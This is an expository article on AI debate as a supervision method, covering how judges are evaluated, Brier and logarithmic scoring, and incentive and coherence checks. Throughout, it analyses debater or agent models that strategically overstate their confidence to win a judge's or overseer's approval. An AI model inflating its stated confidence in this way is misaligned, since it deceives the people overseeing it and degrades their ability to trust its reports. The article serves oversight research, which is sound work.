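# Calibration and consistency checks for judge models evaluating multi-agent debate

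## Debaters, judges and what it means for confidence to match evidence

In AI debate, a method of supervising AI systems, two language models argue over a question and a judge decides which to believe. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Researchers hope that an opponent of equal ability will point out errors the judge would miss alone, so that people can supervise systems whose answers they cannot check themselves. Debaters often say how sure they are, with a number or with words like "clearly" and "probably". A judge that accepts these statements without question can reward the debater that sounds more confident. Calibration checks compare stated confidence with what turns out to be true. Consistency checks look for conflicts among a debater's statements, or for changes in a judge's verdict when only an irrelevant detail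 of the debate has changed.

### Debate with a judge, and debate without one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever improves one debater's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount.

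Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point at which the debaters stop, rather than compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali. This works if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiment. In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters competed to convince it.

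Newer designs often give the debaters different roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic argues that it is wrong. A weaker judge model decides between them, and both debaters learn from the verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may also agree with the answer it reviews.

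To find out what the opponent in a debate contributes, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant argues unopposed for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Their consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time. They meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers without being able to tell true ones from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has much the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

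Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) suspect that it is weak because consultants can be assigned a wrong answer to defend. They also compare debate with a judge that answers the question unaided. An advantage over the unaided judge is stronger evidence that debate helps than an advantage over consultancy.

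A different practice is called multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, let several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds the copies usually converge. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 77% for a single model to 85%. There is no separate judge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, take a majority vote after the last round, and in one version each model gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 for the others to read. Overstated confidence can therefore do harm in both practices. It may sway the judge in a judged debate and the other debaters in multi-agent debate, where the models are in effect judging one another.

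### What the judge reports

In the original debate game, the judge only names a winner. Elasky and colleagues instead ask the judge whether the proposed answer is correct. A single verdict of either kind does not show how close the decision was. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues recover some of this information by asking the same judge eight times and averaging the verdicts. If six of the eight favour the solution's author, the author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The 0.75 measures how consistently the judge returns the same verdict, not how likely the solution is to be correct. A judge with a fixed misconception could favour a wrong solution all eight times.

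Other judges grade the argument instead of the answer. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) use a rubric that scores instruction following, quality of justification and grounding in evidence, and flags critical failures. An argument can score high on grounding and still reach a wrong conclusion.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges pick one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). This scale also needs care, because a judge with no idea which statement is true should give each a probability of 50% but might reasonably enter a confidence of 0. Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by having the judge divide 100% between the two answers, for instance 70% and 30%. These percentages can be compared directly with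 how often the judge is right.

### One medical claim, four quantities

Suppose a debater argues that a certain drug is a safe and effective way to prevent strokes in people over seventy. It assigns this claim a probability of 65%, but it reports 90% to the judge and cites a clinical trial. The claim is true only if the drug prevents strokes in this age group and does not cause serious bleeding. The debater assigns 80% to the first step and 75% to the second.

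The debater's belief is the 65%, defined as the probability it would give if nothing depended on its answer. The judge never sees this number. Researchers sometimes look for traces of it inside the model. For example, Keramati and colleagues record the probability the model assigned to each word fragment as it wrote. However, these probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, and a model can write a false sentence in very predictable wording.

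Stated confidence is the probability a debater reports, such as 90%. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for belief (*q*) and stated confidence (*r*) because two different faults can make a stated number wrong. If a debater assigns a probability of 65% to a set of claims and only half of them are true, its belief is miscalibrated. If it believes 65% but reports 90% because the higher number helps it win, it is overstating strategically, even if its belief is perfectly calibrated. Better training in estimating probabilities would address the miscalibration but not the motive to overstate.

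The support that the evidence gives the claim is a separate quantity, the probability that a careful reader with ordinary background knowledge would assign to the claim after reading the trial. This number doesn't appear in trial reports. Two careful readers might settle on 60% and 70%, but they would probably agree that 90% is too high.

Finally, the judge has its own confidence in the claim. After hearing the argument, it may give the claim an 80% chance of being true, discounting the debater's 90% without knowing how large the discount should be. The judge can also be overconfident even when both debaters report their confidence honestly.

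### Calibration, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

A debater is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. The same definition applies to judges. Michael and colleagues measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort judgments into bins ten percentage points wide, take the gap in each bin between confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of judgments in it. Suppose a debater states 90% confidence in 60 claims, of which 48 are true, and 60% confidence in another 40, of which 24 are true. In the first group 80% of the claims are true, a gap of ten points, and in the second 60% are true, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

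In Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters and human judges, the figure for the judges' final decisions was 0.11 after debates and 0.17 after consultancies. Judges who gave a confidence of 90% or more were overconfident in every condition. Models in multi-agent debate can be much worse calibrated. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that answers with a stated confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7, so a judge would have gained nothing by preferring the more confident answers.

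Calibrated confidence can still be useless to a judge. If half of the claims in a set are true, a debater that gives 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the judge distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same weakness in weather forecasts that repeat the historical record for the date. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. For a yes-or-no claim, a sharp forecast is near 0% or 100%.

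The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

(*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A debater that states 90% confidence in a claim scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is false. One that always states 50% scores 0.25 either way. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

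That property now has a general name. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief; under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a worse one. The medical claim shows how this works for the Brier score. By its own belief, the debater expects the claim to be true with probability 0.65 and false with probability 0.35. Its expected penalties are:

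- if it states 65%: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275
- if it states 90%: 0.65 × 0.10² + 0.35 × 0.90² = 0.2900

Honesty lowers the expected Brier penalty by 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 exaggeration. In general, a debater with belief *q* who reports *r* has an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)² and controls only the second term.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome rather than its square, the same debater's expected penalty would be 0.455 for stating 65% and only 0.35 for stating 100%, so it would have an incentive to exaggerate. Michael and colleagues rank their judges by a logarithmic score, which is strictly proper like the Brier score but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, since the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero.

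A proper scoring rule makes honest confidence reports a debater's best strategy only when the score is its sole incentive, so the rule doesn't guarantee honesty from a debater that is also rewarded for winning.

### Three tests of the 90%

Any test assumes that the judge treats a debater's statement as a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy in three of five pairs of debater and judge models. In the other two, the judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, and did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than their judges at recognising wrong answers. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, five pairs are too few to tell which mattered more.

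To check evidence, the judge asks whether the trial exists, whether the quoted words appear in the report, and whether the results support the claim as strongly as the debater stated. Software can check the quotation. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues gave debaters and judges a tool that verifies whether a quoted passage occurs in the source article. Assessing how strongly the results support the claim takes more judgment. The trial may have found fewer strokes, but if only a tenth of its participants were over seventy and it followed them for a single year, 90% confidence would be too high even though every quotation passed the check.

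The check requires the source itself and a reader who can judge how much its results support. It cannot reveal evidence that the debater left out, such as a second trial with more bleeding. This gap is serious. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, 52% of the wrong judgments involved a dishonest consultant from whom the judge could not extract the key evidence, even though the interface marked verbatim quotations as genuine. The check also cannot reveal what the debater believes. If the trial had been strong enough to justify 90% confidence, a debater that stated 90% but privately held 65% would have passed.

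The judge can check coherence without opening the trial or knowing anything about strokes, by comparing the debater's numbers with one another. The claim requires both steps to hold, so it can't be more probable than the less probable step. With steps at 80% and 75%, its probability is at most 75%. If the steps are independent, it is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. It is higher if they tend to fail together and lower, down to 55%, if they tend to fail separately. The debater's private 65% is within the possible range of 55% to 75%, but the stated 90% is well above it.

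The judge needs a probability for each step and agreement that the claim depends on both. If the claim could also be true for some unrelated reason, 90% might still be coherent. The check also cannot show which number is wrong, and a debater that expects it can adjust the step probabilities to pass. If the debater gives 95% for each of two independent steps, their joint probability is just over 90%, and the conflict disappears without any new evidence. One remedy is to have someone else supply the probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater splits its argument into subclaims and its opponent assigns a probability to each.

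The calibration test compares the debater's stated 90% with its record. One outcome proves little, because if the drug turns out to be safe and effective, the debater earns a Brier score of 0.01, better than the 0.1225 that an honest 65% would have earned. The judge therefore has to collect many claims that the debater stated at 90%. If the debater's beliefs are calibrated and it habitually turns 65% into 90%, only about 65 in every hundred of these claims will be true. Smaller exaggerations take more claims to detect. Even for an honest debater, chance moves the share of true claims among a hundred by about three percentage points either way, so telling 85% from 90% takes several hundred claims. Michael and colleagues faced this shortage of data with 413 sessions across four conditions, so they used the judges' probabilities from every turn to fill the bins of their calibration curves.

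The test also needs outcomes that someone can establish, and these are scarce for the hard questions debate is meant for. The debater's habits must stay the same while the record builds up. Even then, the test doesn't identify which individual claims are inflated. If a debater reports 90% confidence and is right 65% of the time, the record can't show whether it sincerely believed 90% or believed 65% and overstated it. To distinguish these cases, Zhou and colleagues first record a model's confidence, then ask it to report again on the same answer and evidence under different rules for how high confidence is rewarded.

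## Theory: when overstating confidence pays

When a debater is scored for accuracy and also rewarded for winning, the best confidence level for it to report depends on the size of the reward for winning, the weight given to the accuracy score and how the judge responds to confidence.

### A judge with a cutoff

Zhou and colleagues study systems in which several models each submit an answer with a stated confidence, and a coordinator keeps the few answers with the highest numbers. A model gains a benefit *b*, such as influence over the final decision, if the coordinator keeps its answer. It also receives a score based on the Brier rule, 1 − (*r* − *y*)², multiplied by a weight *η*. Raising the report from the belief *q* to *q* + *d* lowers the expected score by *d*², so it costs the model *ηd*². If the honest report misses the cutoff and the higher one clears it, overstating pays whenever

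*b* > *ηd*²

The medical debater is 65% confident but reports 90%, which incurs a penalty of 0.0625*η*. If a win is worth 1 and the weight *η* is also 1, the debater gains sixteen times what it loses. Only an *η* above 16 would deter it.

Even that weight is too small if a smaller exaggeration is enough. Suppose the judge accepts any claim stated at 70% or more. The debater then reports 70% for a penalty of 0.0025*η*, and the weight would have to exceed 400 to deter this. With a cutoff at 66%, it would have to exceed 10,000. Zhou and colleagues prove that for every finite weight and every positive benefit, some cases are close enough to the cutoff that an honest report is not the best one. This is because the debater gets the whole benefit at the cutoff, while the penalty starts at zero and grows with the square of the exaggeration.

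A larger weight still narrows the range in which debaters gain by overstating their confidence. The largest worthwhile exaggeration is √(*b*/*η*), so with a benefit *b* of 1 and a weight *η* of 100, only debaters within ten percentage points of the cutoff have a reason to exaggerate.

In a debate, the cutoff may be the confidence the opponent reports. Suppose *b*/*η* is 0.0625, so that each debater would overstate its confidence by up to 25 points to win. An opponent with a belief of 60% would report as much as 85%, so the medical debater must report more than 85% to be sure of staying ahead. Both reports can rise even though neither debater has learned anything new. Zhou and colleagues derive their condition with the other reports held fixed, so it doesn't predict where the two reports would end up.

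### A judge whose trust rises gradually

Many judges have no cutoff and simply find a claim somewhat more believable when the debater sounds surer. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an AI agent that reports its confidence in a proposed action to an overseer. The overseer approves with a probability *g*(*r*) that depends on the report. Leaving out a term that the agent cannot influence, its expected payoff is

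−*w*_C(*r* − *q*)² + *w*_A *R* *g*(*r*)

Here *w*_C is the weight on calibration, *w*_A is the weight on approval, and *R*, between 0 and 1, is the reward for the approved action. At the best report, a slightly higher number would cost as much in score as it gains in approval. The extra cost is 2*w*_C(*r* − *q*) per unit of confidence and the extra gain is *w*_A *R* *g*′(*r*), where *g*′ is the slope of the approval curve. Setting them equal gives the inflation:

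*r* − *q* = *w*_A *R* *g*′(*r*) / (2*w*_C)

If the chance of approval rises by one percentage point for each added point of stated confidence and the reward is 1, this reduces to *w*_A/(2*w*_C). With *w*_C = 1 and *w*_A = 0.5, the inflation is 0.25, so the medical debater moves from 65% to 90%. It gains 0.125 from the extra chance of approval and loses 0.0625 on the score.

Making the calibration weight ten times larger cuts the inflation to 2.5 points, but no finite weight removes it. Every debater exaggerates a little under a gradual judge, whereas debaters far from the line report honestly under a cutoff. A judge twice as responsive to confidence produces twice the inflation. If the approval function is curved, using its slope at the debater's belief approximates the inflation well only when *w*_A is small relative to *w*_C. If the curve has a much steeper section higher up, the best report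 can jump there.

The scoring rule affects which debaters exaggerate most. Under the Brier score, two debaters facing the same slope overstate their confidence by the same number of percentage points, whatever they believe. Under the logarithmic score, the overstatement is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), so a debater with a belief of 95% adds only about a fifth as much as one with a belief of 65%.

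A judge who knows that everyone adds 25 points could subtract them. This would correct the judge's estimate but leave the incentive to overstate, because each extra point a debater reports would still raise the judge's trust by a point. An honest debater reporting 65% would now look like one that believes 40%. The correction also fails near the top of the scale, where every debater with a belief above 75% reports 100% and the judge cannot tell them apart. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models senders who can lie but lose utility by doing so. In that model, senders also exaggerate and cluster at the highest messages.

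### How many scored reports reveal an inflation

A calibration test can detect confidence inflated by Δ only when Δ is clearly larger than the variation expected from chance. Among *K* claims stated at confidence *r*, chance alone moves the share that are true by about √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*K*), so the number of claims needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ².

Lovén and colleagues show that 2 ln(1/*α*)/Δ² scored reports are enough to detect an inflation of Δ while keeping the rates of false alarms and missed inflations both below *α*. At a rate of 5%, that is 96 reports for an inflation of 25 points and about 2,400 for one of five points. These figures hold at any level of confidence, but fewer reports are needed where outcomes vary less. Near 90%, about 470 are enough to detect an inflation of five points. For any test based on the outcomes, halving the inflation quadruples the reports needed. The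 exception is a debater that reports 100%, because a single false claim proves the overstatement. If 95% of its claims are true, the judge will need to score 20 on average to find a false one.

According to the inflation formula, a tenfold increase in the calibration weight shrinks the inflation from 25 points to 2.5. The smaller inflation does less harm, but the detection bound implies that the judge needs a hundred times as many scored reports to notice it.

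### The trilemma

The main theorem of Lovén and colleagues is that no agent can always choose the most useful action (helpfulness), report that action's true chance of success (calibration), and obtain approval (autonomy) if the most useful action on some tasks is less likely to succeed than the overseer requires.

In the medical example, suppose the judge requires a reported confidence of at least 70%. A debater that defends the full claim and honestly reports 65% loses. It can win by reporting 70%, but that report is miscalibrated. It can also win with an honest report by defending only the narrower claim that the drug prevents strokes in people over seventy, to which it assigns 80% probability. This claim leaves out the drug's safety, so it gives the judge less information. With a fixed cutoff, an agent can achieve any two of the three goals (winning, calibration and informativeness) at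 the expense of the third, provided that a safer alternative like the narrower claim exists.

The theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule and an agent that knows its own chance of success, which the overseer does not know. It also requires calibration on every task, which is harder to achieve than calibration on average. For example, an agent might have a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 60% chance on the other half. If it reports 75% on all of them, it succeeds 75% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. But an overseer with a cutoff of 70% would approve every proposal, including those with a 60% chance of success. An ordinary calibration test can therefore miss the behaviour that the theorem rules out.

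Once the three goals are defined this way, the impossibility follows almost immediately, since an honest report below the bar does not clear it. The inflation formula is more informative because it gives the size of the distortion. Lovén and colleagues also show that, under a Brier penalty and with the same reward for every task, the overseer's best response is to set the cutoff √(*w*_A *R*/*w*_C) above the real standard.

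Suppose the real standard is 70% and *w*_A *R*/*w*_C is 0.0625, so the cutoff moves up by 25 points to 95%. Agents with beliefs from 70% to 95% will report 95%. An agent with a belief of 65% would have to add 30 points, and the penalty of 0.09 would exceed the benefit of 0.0625, so it reports honestly and the overseer turns it down. The overseer approves the right proposals, but a stated 95% could now mean any belief from 70% to 95%. This solution also works only if the stakes are small. If *w*_A *R*/*w*_C exceeds 0.09 in this example, agents below the standard will report 100%. The ratio is 1, well above that limit, in a debate where a win counts as much as the calibration score.

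### Paying back the benefit of winning

The most direct remedy is to cancel the benefit that tempts the debater to overstate confidence. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012) gives the example of a division head who forecasts demand for a new product. If the forecast is high enough, the company will develop the product and the division head will gain influence. Boutilier's rule pays the expert a proper score and deducts whatever the company's decision is worth to the expert. Every payment rule that makes an honest report the expert's best choice has this form. If winning is worth 1 to the medical debater, the judge deducts 1 after a win, so the debater loses 0.0625*η* by raising the report to 90% and gains nothing.

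The company has to know how much the expert stands to gain. Boutilier proves that if it knows each relevant value to within *δ*, the expert can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting. A small error can still permit a noticeable exaggeration. With *η* = 1, an uncompensated benefit of 0.01 makes it worthwhile to add up to ten points to reach a cutoff. Boutilier points out that such misreports change the decision only when the company is almost indifferent, so they do it little harm. An expert who expects the deduction to exceed the score may also refuse to give a forecast. Keeping the cutoff secret weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, since the expert can guess the cutoff.

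Zhou and colleagues build on this rule. In their audited pivot scoring mechanism, a model receives the benefit of selection plus a payment with four terms:

- **Compensation.** The system deducts the benefit of selection, as in Boutilier's rule.
- **Pivot charge.** The system deducts the loss that the model's participation causes the others. It takes the value their answers would have had without this model, judged by their stated confidence, and subtracts the value they have with it.
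- **Outcome credit.** The model receives the value of the position it occupies if its answer proves correct, and nothing if it proves wrong.
- **Proper score.** The model receives its Brier-based score, multiplied by *η*.

Suppose one position is available, worth 1, and a rival reports 70%. If the medical debater honestly reports 65%, the rival gets the position and the debater incurs no charge. If the debater reports 90%, it gets the position. Its expected outcome credit is 0.65 and its pivot charge is 0.70, the value the rival's answer would have had, so it loses 0.05 in addition to 0.0625*η* in score. The charge matters most for small exaggerations. By reporting 71%, the debater would lose only 0.0036*η* under compensation and scoring alone, but the pivot terms add the same 0.05 loss.

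The pivot charge and outcome credit give the model an incentive to get the right answer selected, but they give the same reward for all reports that lead to the same selection. The proper score breaks these ties, making the model's actual belief its single best report whatever the other models say. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that compensation with a proper score already achieves this for a model that calculates perfectly. The pivot terms protect against miscalculation. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, these terms nearly doubled the average loss from a misreport that changed the selection.

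The mechanism shares the main weakness of Boutilier's rule. If selection brings any benefit that the system has not deducted, a model close enough to the cutoff will gain by exaggerating. With an undeducted benefit of 0.01 and *η* = 1, a debater half a point behind its rival could add one point and lose only 0.0051. The proof also does not cover collusion between models.

### Checking only some of the answers

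Computing the outcome credit and the score requires checking whether an answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues limit the checking by auditing each answer with a fixed probability *ε*. The system divides the payments that depend on the outcome by *ε* and makes them only for audited answers. If *ε* is 0.1 and a model's score would have been 0.9, it receives 9 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, which still averages 0.9.

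The incentives stay the same because the average payment is unchanged, but individual payments vary widely. Here the standard deviation is 2.7, three times the average payment, and in general the variance grows in proportion to 1/*ε*. The argument assumes that models maximize their average payment, regardless of variance. The system must also draw the audits after the reports, independently of their contents, and include answers that it did not select.

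Audits of rejected answers matter because of an older problem with forecasts that drive decisions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert who doesn't care which one the company chooses agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements to the forecast, measured by a proper scoring rule, and sees the outcome only of the investment it makes. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

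Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule gives an expert a strict incentive to forecast honestly if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market with many experts, every option must have some chance of being chosen, and that dividing the score by that chance restores the incentive. They compare this to a teaching assistant who marks one question per exam. Students prepare evenly only if any question might be marked and the less likely ones count for more. The decision maker must therefore sometimes choose an option that looks worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the same problem for AI systems whose predictions influence people's decisions.

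Losing claims are easier to audit when the debate is about facts. Whether a drug is safe and effective doesn't depend on which debater wins, so a judge can audit the losing claim without acting on it. This is harder when the debate is about what to do and only the chosen action has a visible result.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. An expert paid a Brier score for the prediction would recommend actions with predictable results, including predictably bad ones. The paper proves that if a payment rule never discourages the best recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty only about the outcome's expected value to the decision maker. Such rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. With several experts, none should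 stand to profit if the project fails. A critic paid whenever the chosen plan turns out badly, for example, could gain by steering the judge towards a bad plan.

### Letting another model report the confidence

The conflict also disappears if the model that reports confidence earns no reward for approval. Lovén and colleagues propose an actor that chooses the action and a separate critic that reports the action's chance of success. Training rewards the critic only for calibration, so its *w*_A is zero and the formula gives zero inflation.

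The critic must know as much as the actor about the chance of success. An error of five percentage points in the critic's estimate adds only 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, but it can put claims within five points of the approval cutoff on the wrong side. An ordinary debate opponent cannot serve as the critic unless its rewards change, because it gains when the judge doubts the other side and would have reason to report too low a number.

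Lovén and colleagues also consider an agent that hands tasks below the cutoff to a trusted delegate. Honest reporting then depends on enforcement, because the agent could still gain by exaggerating.

### When nobody scores the report

Without a score, a confidence report becomes what economists call cheap talk, a message that brings the sender no penalty even if it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when their interests differ somewhat. In equilibrium, where each responds as well as possible to the other, the sender reveals only which of several intervals its information falls into.

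In a standard example, the judge initially considers every debater belief from 0% to 100% equally likely. The debater wants the judge's final confidence to be ten points above the debater's own belief, and both sides want to minimise the squared distance from their targets. The most informative equilibrium then has just two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%", and the judge responds with the midpoints, 15% and 65%. A debater with a belief of exactly 30% wants the judge at 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Any finer division would give some debaters a reason to claim the next interval up. If the debater wants to add 25 points or more, its message conveys no information.

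A debater whose only objective is to win does best when the judge is as confident as possible in its position. Every such debater would therefore send any message that raised the judge's confidence, whatever it believed, and a judge that understood this would ignore all such messages. Overstating would then bring no benefit, but stated confidence would also carry no information. A credulous judge is worse off because it rewards exaggerations that debaters can make without penalty.

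### Applying the results to debate

Neither 2026 paper models a debate. Zhou and colleagues fix each answer and its evidence before the model states its confidence, and Lovén and colleagues study one agent facing an overseer who has committed to an approval rule. In a debate, the debater also chooses its arguments, and its opponent can reply. The opponent might point out that a stated confidence of 90% is more than the trial supports, and the judge might then trust the debater less than if it had said 70%. The approval curve would then slope downwards, and the same inflation formula would imply that the debater should understate its confidence.

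The quantity to measure in an actual judge is therefore the slope, which is how much the verdict changes with the debater's stated confidence. An experimenter can measure it by varying the stated confidence while keeping the argument and evidence the same. If the verdict doesn't change, the debater gains nothing by exaggerating, however large its reward for winning.

The formulas apply even if the model does not reason about its incentives. Lovén and colleagues prove that a training step starting from honest reports raises the average report when reports follow a bell curve and training combines a Brier penalty with a reward for approval. A cutoff can be less of a problem for training methods that try only small changes, because slightly higher reports that still miss the cutoff bring no reward, so the model may stay honest.

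Compensation has a drawback specific to debate. Debaters look for flaws in each other's arguments because winning is rewarded, and deducting the full value of a win would remove that incentive. Zhou and colleagues' outcome credit replaces part of the incentive by rewarding a model whose selected answer is correct, but it doesn't reward a critic for exposing an error.

The lack of outcomes is the most serious obstacle. Inverse weighting can compensate for rare audits, but not for a question that can never be checked, because its audit probability is zero. Mixing such questions with checkable ones helps only if the debater cannot tell them apart. If it can, its best strategy is to report honestly where a score is possible and exaggerate elsewhere. For uncheckable questions, a judge needs tests that work without outcomes, such as protocols that reward an opponent for finding inconsistent probabilities.

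## Theory: protocols that test a debater's probabilities against each other

The medical debater's 90% conflicts with the 80% and 75% it gives to the two steps of its claim, so a judge can reject the 90% without knowing whether the drug is safe and effective. Such tests therefore suit questions whose answers nobody can check. Some need only the rules of probability, while others are full debate protocols that reward one debater for predicting how the other's probabilities will conflict.

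### Rules that every set of probabilities must obey

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) lists ten rules that relate the probabilities of connected claims. Four of them could reveal inconsistencies in the medical debater's probabilities.

| Rule | What must hold | How the stated 90% could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | A claim that needs two steps is no more probable than either step | The debater gives safety 75% |
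| Negation | A claim and its opposite add up to 100% | The debater gives 25% to "ineffective or unsafe", for a total of 115% |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | It gives effectiveness 80%, and safety 75% if the drug is effective, so the claim should get 60% |
| Expected evidence | Today's probability is the average of what it would become after each possible finding | It expects 92% after a good second trial and 60% after a bad one, and thinks them equally likely, which averages 76% |

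The conditional rule is the strictest of these. If the debater gives only the probabilities of the two steps, the probability of the conclusion can be anywhere from 55% to 75%. If the debater also gives the probability that the drug is safe if it works, the probability of the conclusion can have only one value.

All of these rules require the judge to know how the claims are logically related. For example, the opposite of "safe and effective" is "ineffective or unsafe". If the judge asked about "ineffective and unsafe" instead, an honest debater's probabilities for the two claims would not add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the related questions, then used another model call to discard those that lacked the intended relation.

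### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Violations of the negation rule and the conditional rule are hard to compare directly, but betting gives them a common unit. Suppose the debater must buy and sell tickets at its stated probabilities, and each ticket pays 1 if its claim is true. A bettor sells the debater a ticket on the whole claim for 0.90 and buys one on safety for 0.75, gaining 0.15. If the whole claim is true, the drug is safe, so the safety ticket pays what the bettor owes. If the whole claim is false, the bettor owes nothing. The bettor therefore keeps at least 0.15 either way, or 0.075 for each unit staked.

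A set of bets that cannot lose is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. The medical debater, for example, could move both the 90% and the 75% to 82.5%, a change of 7.5 points each. In one case from the paper, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a share's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, which guaranteed a bettor a profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

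Paleka and colleagues use a market in which prices move as the bettor trades. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to a claim and *p*′ to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *p*′)) + √((1 − *p*)*p*′))

Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check. Some tolerance is needed because a model's answers vary slightly between runs. The medical debater's 90% and 25% give a profit of 0.041. The measure is stricter near the ends of the scale. For example, 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057.

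### Coherent forecasters are often more accurate, but coherence is not enough

Paleka and colleagues compared these profits with Brier scores for a range of forecasters built on models from 2024, using 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 generated from news articles. The more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Profit summed over all ten rules correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The conditional rule had the highest correlation on the market questions, at 0.92. On the news questions its correlation was 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for a version of the same rule with three linked claims. The negation rule was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Part of the overall relationship reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent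 and more accurate. Error rates on a standard knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

The later test by Andrews and Sarkar also found a strong relationship. They asked fifteen models for the probabilities of fourteen overlapping events in a share's next-day return, each in a separate session. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. However, the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A large difference in coherence may therefore correspond to a very small difference in accuracy.

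Easy checks can also make a model look more coherent than it is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 paper on a forecasting benchmark, reports that most models scored very well on two simple checks, for nested thresholds and mutually exclusive outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they added questions linking two shares or several days.

A forecaster can be coherent and wrong. For example, one that is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% obeys every rule of probability. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and expected-evidence checks, but it fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional rule tracks accuracy so well.

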